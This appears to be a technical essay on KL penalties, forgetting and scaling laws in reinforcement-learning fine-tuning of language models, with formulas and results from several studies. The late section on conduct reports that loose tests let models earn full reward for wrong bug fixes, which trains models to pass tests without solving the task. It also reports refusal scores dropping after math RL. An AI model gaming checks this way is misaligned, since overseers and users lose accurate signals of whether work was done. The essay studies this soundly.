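Here p is the starting success rate, which in that paper means the chance of a right answer once the model has chosen a valid strategy. With p = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the exponential is 0.0067 and q is 0.1/0.106, or about 0.94. Training raises the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by exactly 1/λ, in this case from −2.2 to 2.8.

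The table gives the formulas' results for other values of λ, all with a starting success rate of 10%. KL values are in nats per completion.

| λ | Final success rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reward gained / λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 1.96 | 2.26 | 4.21 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 | 6.70 | 9.00 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 2.30 | 87.7 | 90.0 |

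At λ = 0.1, the reverse KL has already reached ln(1/p), or 2.30 nats, the distance to the nearest policy that always succeeds, so a smaller penalty makes no difference to it. The penalty still limits forward KL, which would otherwise grow without bound as the failure rate approaches zero. But at λ = 0.01, forward KL reaches that limit only when the policy fails about three times in 10⁴³ attempts, so the limit has no practical effect.

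A KL penalty limits learning as well as drift. If the base model solves a task once in a million attempts, training with λ = 0.2 raises the log-odds of success by 5, which brings the success rate to only 0.015%. Reaching 50% would require lowering λ to about 0.07. Developers therefore have a reason to weaken the penalty when they want a model to learn tasks far beyond its current ability, and those tasks also require the most drift from the base model.

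Published values of λ are hard to compare because programs differ in how they count KL. The formulas above use the KL of a whole completion. If a program instead subtracts λ times the average KL per token from the completion's reward, then λ = 0.2 on a 1,000-token completion has the same effect as λ = 0.0002 in the table.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also proves that, on training prompts, the distance between the model and its limiting policy shrinks at least exponentially with training time. The proof assumes that training prompts have unrelated internal representations, that these representations stay frozen while a linear layer on top learns, and that updates are exact and very small. Under these conditions, drift on a training prompt levels off at a value that depends on λ and the starting success rate. The formula doesn't include the amount of pretraining, so this curve doesn't imply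 a threshold ratio either.

### Penalties and early stopping

In the best-known experiments on the KL penalty, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained language models against a proxy reward model and judged them with a "gold" reward model that stood in for people's true preferences. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on the model's KL divergence from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier in training, which they compare to early stopping. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so they set the penalty to zero in all their other RL experiments. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

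Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL method that already implicitly penalises the KL between a recent version of the model and the current one. This penalty restricts only how fast the model changes, but it made the KL from the initial model grow much more slowly. They did not know why it caused less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

The two-outcome case shows why a KL penalty can resemble early stopping. If all right answers are alike and all wrong answers are alike, the success rate fully describes the model. Unpenalised training raises that rate from its starting point towards 100%, passing through q, where penalised training stops. For example, starting from 10%, halting an unpenalised run at 94.3% gives the same model as training indefinitely with λ = 0.2. Early stopping and the penalty give different models when some right answers are more common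 than others, because unpenalised training also narrows the variety of answers.

In practice, the equivalence does not hold for very long runs. Without a penalty, the developer has to choose when to stop, and one who uses as much compute on RL as on pretraining has not stopped early. With a penalty and a fixed reference, the hypothetical run could continue for 730,000 steps without passing the ceiling. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty doesn't improve a model at a given distance from the reference, but they are not evidence against using it to limit that distance.

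Later work has confirmed that true reward follows regular curves in KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies a formula from earlier RL research to DPO and similar methods. With d as the square root of reverse KL, the formula is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where a and b are fitted constants. It halved the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(a/b), so the whole gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

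Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their new law accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. It fits with an R² between 97% and 99%, including when they apply the exponential reweighting directly instead of using RL.

Unlike the fitted forgetting curves, these curves have a definite point beyond which more optimisation makes the result worse. But that point is measured in nats and depends on the quality of the proxy, not on the amount of pretraining. It marks where the proxy stops being a good guide to the gold reward, and the model's earlier abilities could fade before or after that.

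### Which objectives keep old behaviour

A model can stay within a KL budget and still lose a particular behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* examines this with two bell curves, as in the toy model of Chen and colleagues. One curve represents the old behaviour and has weight w. Forgetting can mean that w falls to zero or that this curve moves away from its original position.

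Supervised training on new data alone has its optimum at w = 0, even if the model starts with a perfect copy of the old curve. When a share of the training data comes from the old behaviour, the optimal w equals that share. The Apple experiments found that 1% replay cuts forgetting by at least half, far more than this result would suggest. The bell curves have no prompts, but a language model can use the prompt to determine which kind of text to write, so a small share of old text can preserve the old behaviour on prompts that call for it.

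The paper's guarantee that KL-penalised RL keeps old behaviour depends on a target that already contains it. Its appendix gives a reward that would produce such a target:

$$R(y) = \lambda \ln \frac{p_{\text{target}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Unlike a test of whether code runs correctly, this reward reinforces any output that the reference model produces too rarely, including old behaviour.

With a reward of 1 for new behaviour and 0 for old, and curves that do not overlap, the reweighting formula gives

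$$w^* = \frac{w_0}{w_0 + (1-w_0)\,e^{1/\lambda}},$$

where w₀ is the old behaviour's weight in the reference model. If w₀ is one half and λ is 0.2, w\* is 0.7%. The paper's definition counts any weight above zero as avoiding this kind of forgetting, but a user would see the old behaviour about once in 150 answers.

The KL penalty protects the old curve less when the curves overlap, because the tail of the new curve gives the old region some probability. Abandoning the old curve then adds only a finite amount of KL, and less when the curves are close. The paper analyses TTT-Discover, a 2026 method that continues training a model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem, with a KL penalty to a fixed reference. If the model can adjust only w, the old weight falls to exactly zero unless λ exceeds a critical value. For a reference with equal weights, rewards of 0 and 1, and a value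 of 1 for the parameter that sets how strongly the method favours high rewards, the formula gives a critical λ of 0.24 when the curves' centres are two standard deviations apart and 0.08 when they are four apart.

RL learns only from what the model writes, so a batch may contain no old behaviour. If the old curve has a weight of 1%, a batch of 64 samples misses it 53% of the time. Drawing 5% of the samples from old data cuts this to 2%, and reweighting the samples by a factor of at most 1.05 keeps the average update the same as without replay. Replay therefore steadies RL training without changing its target, although it does change the target in supervised fine-tuning.

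The paper also cites research on how programs calculate the penalty's gradient. Common shortcuts can bias the gradient or even optimise a different objective, and in those cases the ceiling derived above may not hold.

### Prompts outside the penalty

RL programs normally compute the penalty on the model's answers to training prompts, so a model can stay close to its reference on coding tasks and change on questions about medicine or ethics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* has a formula for this spillover. Under the assumptions described above, the probability of choosing strategy z on another prompt x′ becomes

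$$\pi(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c_i},$$

where π₀ is the base model, the x_i are the training prompts and c_i measures how much the representation of x′ overlaps with that of x_i.

Suppose 100 training prompts all reward the same strategy and λ is 0.2, so the log-odds of that strategy rise by about 5 on each prompt. On another prompt that has an overlap of 0.1 with each of them, the strategy's log-odds rise by 0.1 × 5 × 100, or 50. If the strategy is wrong for that prompt, the model practically stops using the right one there, even though the KL on each training prompt is only about 2 nats for a strategy that started at 10%. The shifts partly cancel if the training prompts reward different strategies.

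The end point doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but drift on other prompts can grow with the number of different training prompts. This weakens the claim that the end point doesn't depend on the budget. Cursor's Composer 2 runs, for example, never use a prompt twice, so a longer run uses more prompts.

An average KL can also hide large drift on a few prompts. An average of 0.01 nats could come from 0.01 nats on every prompt, or from 1 nat on 1% of prompts and none on the rest. Sabbaghi and colleagues use a limit on average KL to model later fine-tuning because it allows large changes on the new task's prompts while keeping the average change small.

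A direct remedy would be to measure KL on text that represents the old behaviour. Marek and colleagues did this by applying a forward-KL term to replay text, but they tested it only in supervised fine-tuning. To preserve humanlike conduct, a developer would need prompts that bring it out, and the penalty would protect other conduct only to the extent that it resembles what those prompts cover.

### Moving references

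The ceiling also depends on the reference staying fixed. Suppose a developer trains until the model reaches its optimum, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. Each phase multiplies the distribution by e^(R/λ) again, so after k phases

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{kR(y)/\lambda}.$$

Running k such phases gives the same result as a single phase with a coefficient of λ/k. Starting from a 10% success rate with λ = 1, the success rate reaches 23% after one phase, 45% after two, 94.3% after five and 99.96% after ten (the first four rows of the table above). In Bayesian terms, the developer has counted the same evidence k times.

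Resetting the reference therefore makes drift depend on the budget again. If the run at compute parity reset its reference every 1,000 steps, it would have 730 phases. A heavy penalty of λ = 10 would then have the same effect as λ = 0.014, and the sum of the two KL divergences could reach 66 nats, compared with 0.001 nats for a single phase. This assumes that every phase reaches its optimum. Reaching it takes longer as failures become rare, so the real drift would probably be smaller.

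Some recent methods use a moving reference by design. OAPL, another method that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* analyses, samples from a frozen, lagging copy of the model and also uses that copy as its reference. The paper proves that the target keeps some old behaviour as long as the reference has some, but the theorem covers only a single phase. SDFT uses a teacher that follows the model as a running average and is also pulled towards demonstrations. If that pull is above zero and training starts close enough to its target, the model settles at the mixture of old and new behaviour in the demonstrations. Without the pull, the teacher only follows the model, so nothing anchors either one.

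The reference model also tends to change between stages of training. RL often starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and a penalty towards that model does nothing to reverse the changes fine-tuning made. A penalty in one stage also doesn't limit how much the next stage changes the model. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with GRPO and then fine-tuned it on code, which cut its score on a mathematics test from 73.0% to 42.3%. A model trained with their own method, FRPO, which seeks a policy whose reward stays high throughout a KL neighbourhood around it, scored 64.5% after the same fine-tuning and was just as good at coding.

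In the FRPO safety experiments, a smaller KL coefficient in the RL stage helped the method find solutions that held up better under later fine-tuning. Staying close to the reference model during one stage can thus make what the model learns in that stage less durable.

### Recent training recipes

Researchers disagree about whether to use the penalty. In work from 2025 and 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues left it out of their GRPO runs, while Sabbaghi and colleagues included it in both their GRPO and FRPO objectives, with the pre-RL model as the reference. TTT-Discover uses a fixed reference to limit how far the model can drift while it is trained for high rewards.

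There are several reasons to drop the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the proxy score without improving the gold score. It also makes tasks that the base model rarely solves harder to learn, and it requires an extra forward pass through the reference model.

In most of the GRPO runs by Chen and colleagues, the penalty made little difference to forgetting, but those runs were too short to show whether a long run needs it. A limit on drift has no effect until the model gets near it. Over hundreds of thousands of steps, forward KL on the training prompts would level off in a run with λ = 0.2 and a fixed reference, but it could keep rising in an unpenalised run. Both runs could have the same budget ratio in FLOP, so a forgetting curve for RL would also need to include λ and the schedule for replacing the reference.

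## What longer reinforcement-learning runs have shown

During a long RL run, a model can lose abilities it had from pretraining and skills it learned earlier in the same run. Only the loss of pretrained abilities weakens the pretrained prior. The loss of earlier RL skills is easier to measure because researchers know when the model learned them and how well it once performed.

The runs in this section are still small compared with pretraining. The longest took about 1,150 update steps, compared with 730,000 for the hypothetical run at compute parity. The largest by text output generated at most 47 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the 10 trillion that the hypothetical developer uses for pretraining.

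### Pretrained abilities after RL

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw pretrained model from Alibaba, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. Each run lasted 200 steps of GRPO and used 48,000 mathematics problems. Each step used 512 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, so each model wrote 1.6 million responses and saw every problem about twice. A second Qwen run added 5,000 coding problems. The table gives scores in percent before and after RL.

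| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, maths RL | Qwen, maths and code RL | Gemma before | Gemma, maths RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Use of software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Refusal accuracy (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 77.1 | 75.9 |
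| Refusal accuracy (WildJailbreak) | 29.4 | 21.0 | 24.7 | 27.3 | 25.6 |

Training on the same mathematics problems moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores on science and tool use in opposite directions. Qwen lost 6.6 points on following instructions and about 8 on each refusal test, while Gemma lost less than 2 on each of these tests. Gemma gained only 2 points on mathematics, compared with Qwen's 12, so training may have changed it less. Adding code increased Qwen's loss on instructions and reduced its losses on refusals. The Qwen runs had the same number of steps, so no single budget figure could explain all these differences.

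A supervised forgetting curve would have predicted far more forgetting than the RL run caused. When the researchers trained Qwen on 40,000 written solutions for one and a half passes, its WildGuardTest score fell by 49.5 points. The RL run trained on 27 times as many responses. If each response counted as one written solution, a power law that used the Apple exponents and passed through the supervised result would predict a drop 1.4 to 4.9 times as large. The actual drop after RL was 7.7 points, about 15% of the supervised one. However, the supervised run used a learning rate fifty times higher, so on-policy data can't explain the whole gap.

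A model's average score can rise even as it stops solving some problems entirely. Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts, can reveal this. On the 2024 AIME competition, mathematics RL raised Qwen's Pass@1 from 15.7% to 33.5% but lowered its Pass@1024 from 90.0% to 83.3%, a loss of two problems out of 30. On GPQA-Diamond, Pass@1024 fell from 100% to 97.5%. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so random guessing would solve every question within 1,024 attempts. On a few questions, the RL model had almost entirely stopped choosing the right option.

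On BoxNet, however, a task that Qwen rarely solved before training, Pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Across 16 responses to each of 240 questions, the average number of distinct solution methods fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the RL model's responses used a method absent from the base model's 16 responses, although the base model might have used it in a larger sample. RL thus reduced the variety of methods Qwen usually used and made some of its rare methods common.

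### Counting answers one by one

A test average has another weakness, which is that a model can forget one fact and learn another without any change in its score. The count that Harmon and colleagues use avoids this by comparing each answer before and after training. If F is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, k is the number of options, and a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after, their corrected figure is

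$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right).$$

The subtracted term estimates how often a lucky guess turned into an unlucky one. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with 15% of the questions going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The correction is 0.067 × 0.3, or 2%, so the model forgot 13% of the questions, although its accuracy fell by only 10 points.

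Harmon and colleagues applied this count to almost 30 combinations of model and later training, using twelve public test sets. Continued pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting in every subject area. Forgetting was greater in the mathematics models and slightly lower in larger models, which agrees in direction with the Apple formula. Reasoning training starting from a base model also caused little forgetting in most areas, but it caused moderate forgetting of general knowledge and a large amount in "culture". The culture group contains only two sets of questions, on sports and film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about culture more broadly.

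The results were mixed when training started from an instruction-tuned model and used a lot of data. Supervised models trained on code forgot a great deal, while those trained on a broader mixture forgot less. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL, forgot almost nothing, but it also gained almost nothing on the mathematics tests its training targeted. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the model had barely changed. They found no single factor that explained the differences.

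They pool RL and supervised training because the two produced similar patterns in their data. That similarity seems to conflict with the matched experiments on on-policy data. But they compared finished models from different developers, with different starting points and amounts of training, and few of those models had gone through RL. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what happens when one developer changes only the method or only the budget.

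Some of the counted forgetting also came from changes in how the models formatted their answers. Code models sometimes put their answers inside a program, and some reasoning models gave a number where the test required a letter. Showing the continued-pretraining models a few worked examples recovered much of the apparent loss. A forgetting curve fitted to the raw counts would therefore overstate how much knowledge training had removed.

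### Skills learned earlier in the run

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* measures both kinds of forgetting in the same models. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text, on five tasks in turn, covering medical images, navigation, mathematics with diagrams, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the model did poorly before this training, because a model may easily retain a task similar to something in its pretraining data.

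The table gives their results, in percentage points, for the version with 4 billion parameters, which averaged 34% on the five tasks before training. Dr.GRPO and GSPO are variants of GRPO, and CPO is the researchers' own method. The drop on earlier tasks is calculated from their averages.

| Method | Accuracy on each task just after learning it | Average drop on the four earlier tasks by the end | Change on 11 tests of pretrained abilities |
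|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 28.1 | −14.6 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 13.6 | −6.4 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 8.2 | — |
| Dr.GRPO | 55.3 | 13.2 | −7.7 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 17.7 | −8.6 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 3.0 | +4.8 |

The unpenalised RL methods caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but still a lot. In the runs of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, training with GRPO on a single task barely reduced performance elsewhere. One likely reason for the difference is that the tasks were unfamiliar, since when the base model rarely succeeds at a task, the nearest policy that solves it is further from the base model. Another likely reason is that training covered several different tasks, each of which may have caused new forgetting.

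Under supervised training and the unpenalised RL methods, forgetting of earlier tasks was about twice the loss on the pretrained tests, so measuring one would misstate the other. Averages also hide large differences between tests. GRPO raised the score on one set of mathematics questions with pictures from 56.9% to 65.1% but lowered the score on questions about photographs from 68.2% to 47.6%. CPO raised the average above the untrained model's but still scored only 49.4% on the photograph questions.

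Among the three unpenalised RL methods, those that learned more also forgot more, as in the LoRA experiments on supervised training. CPO is an exception. After each task, it marks the parameters that moved furthest during that task and then penalises further movement in them, which requires no old data. Average final accuracy was 67.3% when CPO protected these parameters and 56.2% when it protected a random set of the same size.

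The researchers argue that the usual KL penalty fails to prevent forgetting because it applies to the prompts of the current task. In their results for this model, though, the penalty cut the drop on earlier tasks from 13.6 points to 8.2 while reducing learning by less than one point. They base their conclusion on three model sizes, across which the penalty gave no consistent gain in final accuracy.

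Their theoretical argument concerns KL on the old prompts. Let π_old be the model just after it learned an earlier task and π the model now. Their bound is

$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}},$$

where B is the largest possible difference in reward, H is the maximum length of a response, and D̄ is the average per-token KL(π_old || π) over text that the old model writes for the old prompts. With B = 1 and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, a KL of 0.00002 nats per token limits the change to 0.1, and the bound becomes empty at 0.002 nats. It tolerates four times as much KL as the bound of Khan and colleagues before becoming empty, though it uses the opposite direction of KL.

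The researchers also measured D̄ after each stage of training, averaged over all earlier tasks. It was much larger under GSPO than under CPO, and the gap widened in the later stages. This directly measures how drift changes with the amount of RL, although the drift is from the model at the end of each earlier task, not from the base model.

### Whether forgetting slows down

The supervised curves all predict that forgetting is fastest at the start of training. A software-engineering run provides a rough check of this prediction for RL. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to fix bugs in real code, using 7,500 tasks and no KL penalty. Each step used 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, and a task was permanently removed from the training set once all eight attempts succeeded.

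This retirement rule makes forgetting easy to isolate, because the model gets no further practice on retired tasks. The researchers sampled 300 retired tasks from each of three collections at step 350 and gave the model four attempts at each task. They repeated the test on the same tasks with the model from step 500.

| Collection | 4B model, step 350 | 4B model, step 500 | 9B model, step 350 | 9B model, step 500 |
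|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| SWE-rebench | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

In the 4B model, the average reward on mastered tasks fell by 0.10 to 0.12 in 150 steps. The high scores at step 350 rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that many tasks were retired after eight lucky successes in a row. A model that solves a task 80% of the time has a 17% chance of solving it eight times in a row, but a set of such tasks would have averaged about 0.8 at step 350, not the observed 0.95.

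The timing of the forgetting doesn't fit the supervised curves. About four-fifths of the tasks retired by step 350 had already left the training set by step 250. These tasks left with perfect scores and had lost at most about 0.05 by step 350, then lost twice as much in the next 150 steps. Under the LoRA formula, or a power law with the Apple exponents, scores should fall less with each step. The result looks more like the late erosion that Luo and colleagues found after a quiet period. But this is one run, and two measurements can't determine the shape of a curve.

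The training reward gave little warning. Because the remaining tasks get harder as mastered ones leave, Liu and colleagues report an adjusted reward that counts every retired task as solved:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m + (D-m)\,\bar{r}}{D},$$

where D is the number of tasks at the start, m the number retired and r̄ the average reward on the rest. Between steps 250 and 450 this figure fell by only 3.4% of its value, while the score on SWE-bench Verified, a separate test of bug fixing, fell by 13.4%. At step 450 the adjusted reward was 0.614, but 48% of the tasks had retired and the model averaged only 0.258 on the others. If the retired tasks actually scored 0.85, the true figure was about 0.54.

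The 9B column shows a model with 9 billion parameters, trained on the same tasks with the same settings. Its losses were between 0.003 and 0.013, and none differed reliably from zero. The Apple formula predicts that a model 2.25 times as large should forget 1.3 to 1.9 times less, but here it forgot at least eight times less. The two measures aren't equivalent, because the formula predicts a loss on text and this experiment scored success at tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacks the capacity to keep its mastered tasks while it learns the remaining ones. The lower bounds on forgetting that Marek and colleagues found in small models support that idea, but nobody has tested it in these runs.

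In a simple calculation from the same paper, training teaches the model to solve unmastered tasks at rate g, and the model loses mastered ones at rate d, so the share of mastered tasks settles at g/(g + d). If d is one-twentieth of g, that share is about 95%. A retired task gets no more practice, so g is zero and nothing offsets the losses. The same is true of pretrained abilities that the rewarded tasks don't use. How quickly they fade depends entirely on d, which seems to have been close to zero for the 9B model and well above zero for the 4B one.

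The training software also affects d. Liu and colleagues trained the 4B model repeatedly on 160 solvable tasks, with 32 tasks per step. Under two public recipes, reward climbed to about 70% and then fell back. A version that rewarded only properly completed attempts held at 74.5% and began to collapse after 42 passes, or about 210 steps. The researchers then changed the recipe to check the raw text of every tool call, aligned the arithmetic of the training and text-generating programs, and cleared stored calculations whenever the weights changed. Reward then averaged 93.0% over passes 100 to 150 and 95.8% over passes 200 to 230.

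With the same base model, task set and number of responses per step, the model could thus either collapse or solve nearly everything after the same number of steps, depending on the recipe. A forgetting curve plotted against steps would differ between these recipes.

### Laws for RL performance

Researchers have fitted curves to what models gain from RL, and these describe learning, not forgetting. They still bear on the extrapolation, because the ceiling in the LoRA forgetting curve comes from an assumed limit on learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares the two usual forms. The log-sigmoid law, which Khatri and colleagues introduced in 2025, is

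$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where C is the amount of RL compute, R₀ the score before training, A the final plateau, and C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. The log-linear law is

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}}\ln\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}},$$

which adds the same number of points each time compute doubles and has no plateau. Meta has reported gains of this kind in training scores for its Muse Spark model.

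The researchers fitted both laws to their Qwen runs up to step 200, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two laws were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. For the 2024 AIME scores of the mathematics run, R² was 0.979 for the log-sigmoid law and 0.976 for the log-linear one. The next table shows those two fits extended, with steps as the measure of compute.

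| Update steps | Log-sigmoid law | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (end of the fit) | 33.7% | 33.8% |
| 350 (end of the run) | 36.0% | 38.2% |
| 977 | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| 730,000 | 37.9% | 98.1% |

A difference of 2 points at the end of the run grows to 60 points at compute parity. The log-linear law can't hold forever, since it would pass 100% at about 940,000 steps. The plateau is also uncertain. With GPU-hours as the unit, the fitted plateau for the same scores was 36.1%, and on two other tests the best fit put it at 100%, the highest value the researchers allowed.

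The continued runs gave mixed evidence about which law is better. Scores in the mathematics run followed the log-linear law more closely, while scores in the run with added code levelled off and the log-linear law increasingly overpredicted them. Predictions were accurate for mathematics and less accurate for coding and planning. The paper also proves that both laws approximate the same underlying learning process over a limited range, so a good fit within that range is no reason to prefer either law.

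According to the paper, Khatri and colleagues tested their extrapolations only on new problems of the kind used in training, as did Tan and colleagues in a 2026 study of mathematical reasoning. Their success therefore shows that performance on the trained task is predictable for somewhat longer runs, but not that effects on anything else are predictable.

Even a reliable plateau in performance would not limit forgetting. The LoRA curve levels off when learning stops, but the 4B software model kept forgetting after it stopped improving on new problems. Its score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at step 250, and it lost much of its reward on retired tasks between steps 350 and 500. RL keeps updating the model as long as some attempts succeed and others fail, even if its overall score isn't improving.

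### Conduct and reasoning text

These studies provide less evidence about humanlike behaviour and values than about skills. The closest measure is the refusal score in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, which fell by about 8 points for a raw pretrained model after 200 steps of mathematics RL. All the scores in that comparison come from step 200, so they don't show whether the decline would level off. A refusal test also covers only a small part of what people mean by a model's values.

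Testing a base model's values is harder than testing its knowledge. Harmon and colleagues left their tests on safety and moral questions out of every comparison that involved a base model. A few examples can show a base model how to answer a knowledge question, but on a test of truthfulness, the examples would influence the behaviour that the test is meant to measure. This is a serious obstacle to plotting the loss of humanlike values from the end of pretraining onwards.

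There is some evidence of drift in the text that models write. In the 4B software model, attempts that ended early because of malformed or cut-off output rose from 3 of 1,200 at step 350 to 28 of 1,200 at step 500 on retired R2E-Gym tasks, although such output earned a reward of −1 during training. The 25 extra failures account for at most 0.04 of the 0.10 fall in reward on these tasks, even if all of them would otherwise have succeeded. Most of the decline therefore came from attempts that were well formed but wrong. In the 9B model, the number of malformed attempts stayed at 1.

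Harmon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which Alibaba trained with GRPO after continued pretraining on mathematics, forgot a substantial amount in many subjects. The model often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. They compared it with the mathematics base model, so the earlier continued pretraining does not explain the change. They don't know how much of it came from GRPO and how much from other parts of the instruction training. Other RL-trained models in the same study did not have this problem, so RL alone does not reliably produce unreadable text at these budgets.

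A model's conduct also depends on which wrong answers the reward accepts. Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 coding tasks that had passed the standard validation and found that a plausible but wrong fix would still earn full reward on 5,351 of them. When they made the tests stricter on 4,889 of these tasks, the model mastered fewer of them but did better on new problems. It scored 59.1% at step 200, while no checkpoint trained with the loose tests exceeded 55.5% through step 350. Two runs with identical budgets can therefore teach different habits, and one of them can reward the model for passing tests without fixing the bug. A forgetting curve leaves out this difference, which may matter more to a model's values than the number of steps.

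### Extending these results to pretraining scale

At compute parity, the results for the two software models lead to opposite predictions. If the 4B model kept losing 0.10 of reward every 150 steps, its reward on retired tasks would reach zero about 1,300 steps after step 500, less than 0.3% of the way through the hypothetical run. If the 9B model truly lost no reward on its retired tasks, it would keep all of it for the full 730,000 steps. Neither extrapolation is very reliable, but the two models were trained on the same tasks with the same settings and differ only in size, by a factor of about two.

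The budget ratio does not explain why the 4B model forgot mastered tasks while the 9B model showed no measurable forgetting after the same number of RL steps. Both runs processed at most 8.4 billion tokens by step 500, so the ratio was below 0.001 if pretraining used 10 trillion tokens. The 4B model's result shows that a low ratio does not rule out forgetting.

Testing the pretrained prior itself would take more than repeated measurements of skill. Researchers would have to save checkpoints throughout a much longer run and compare each with the base model on the same ordinary text, measuring KL in both directions. They would also need tests of behavior that don't depend on answer format. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* shows that tracking KL on old prompts is feasible for a sequence of tasks. The same procedure with the base model as the reference would directly measure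 how far RL moves a model from its pretrained prior.
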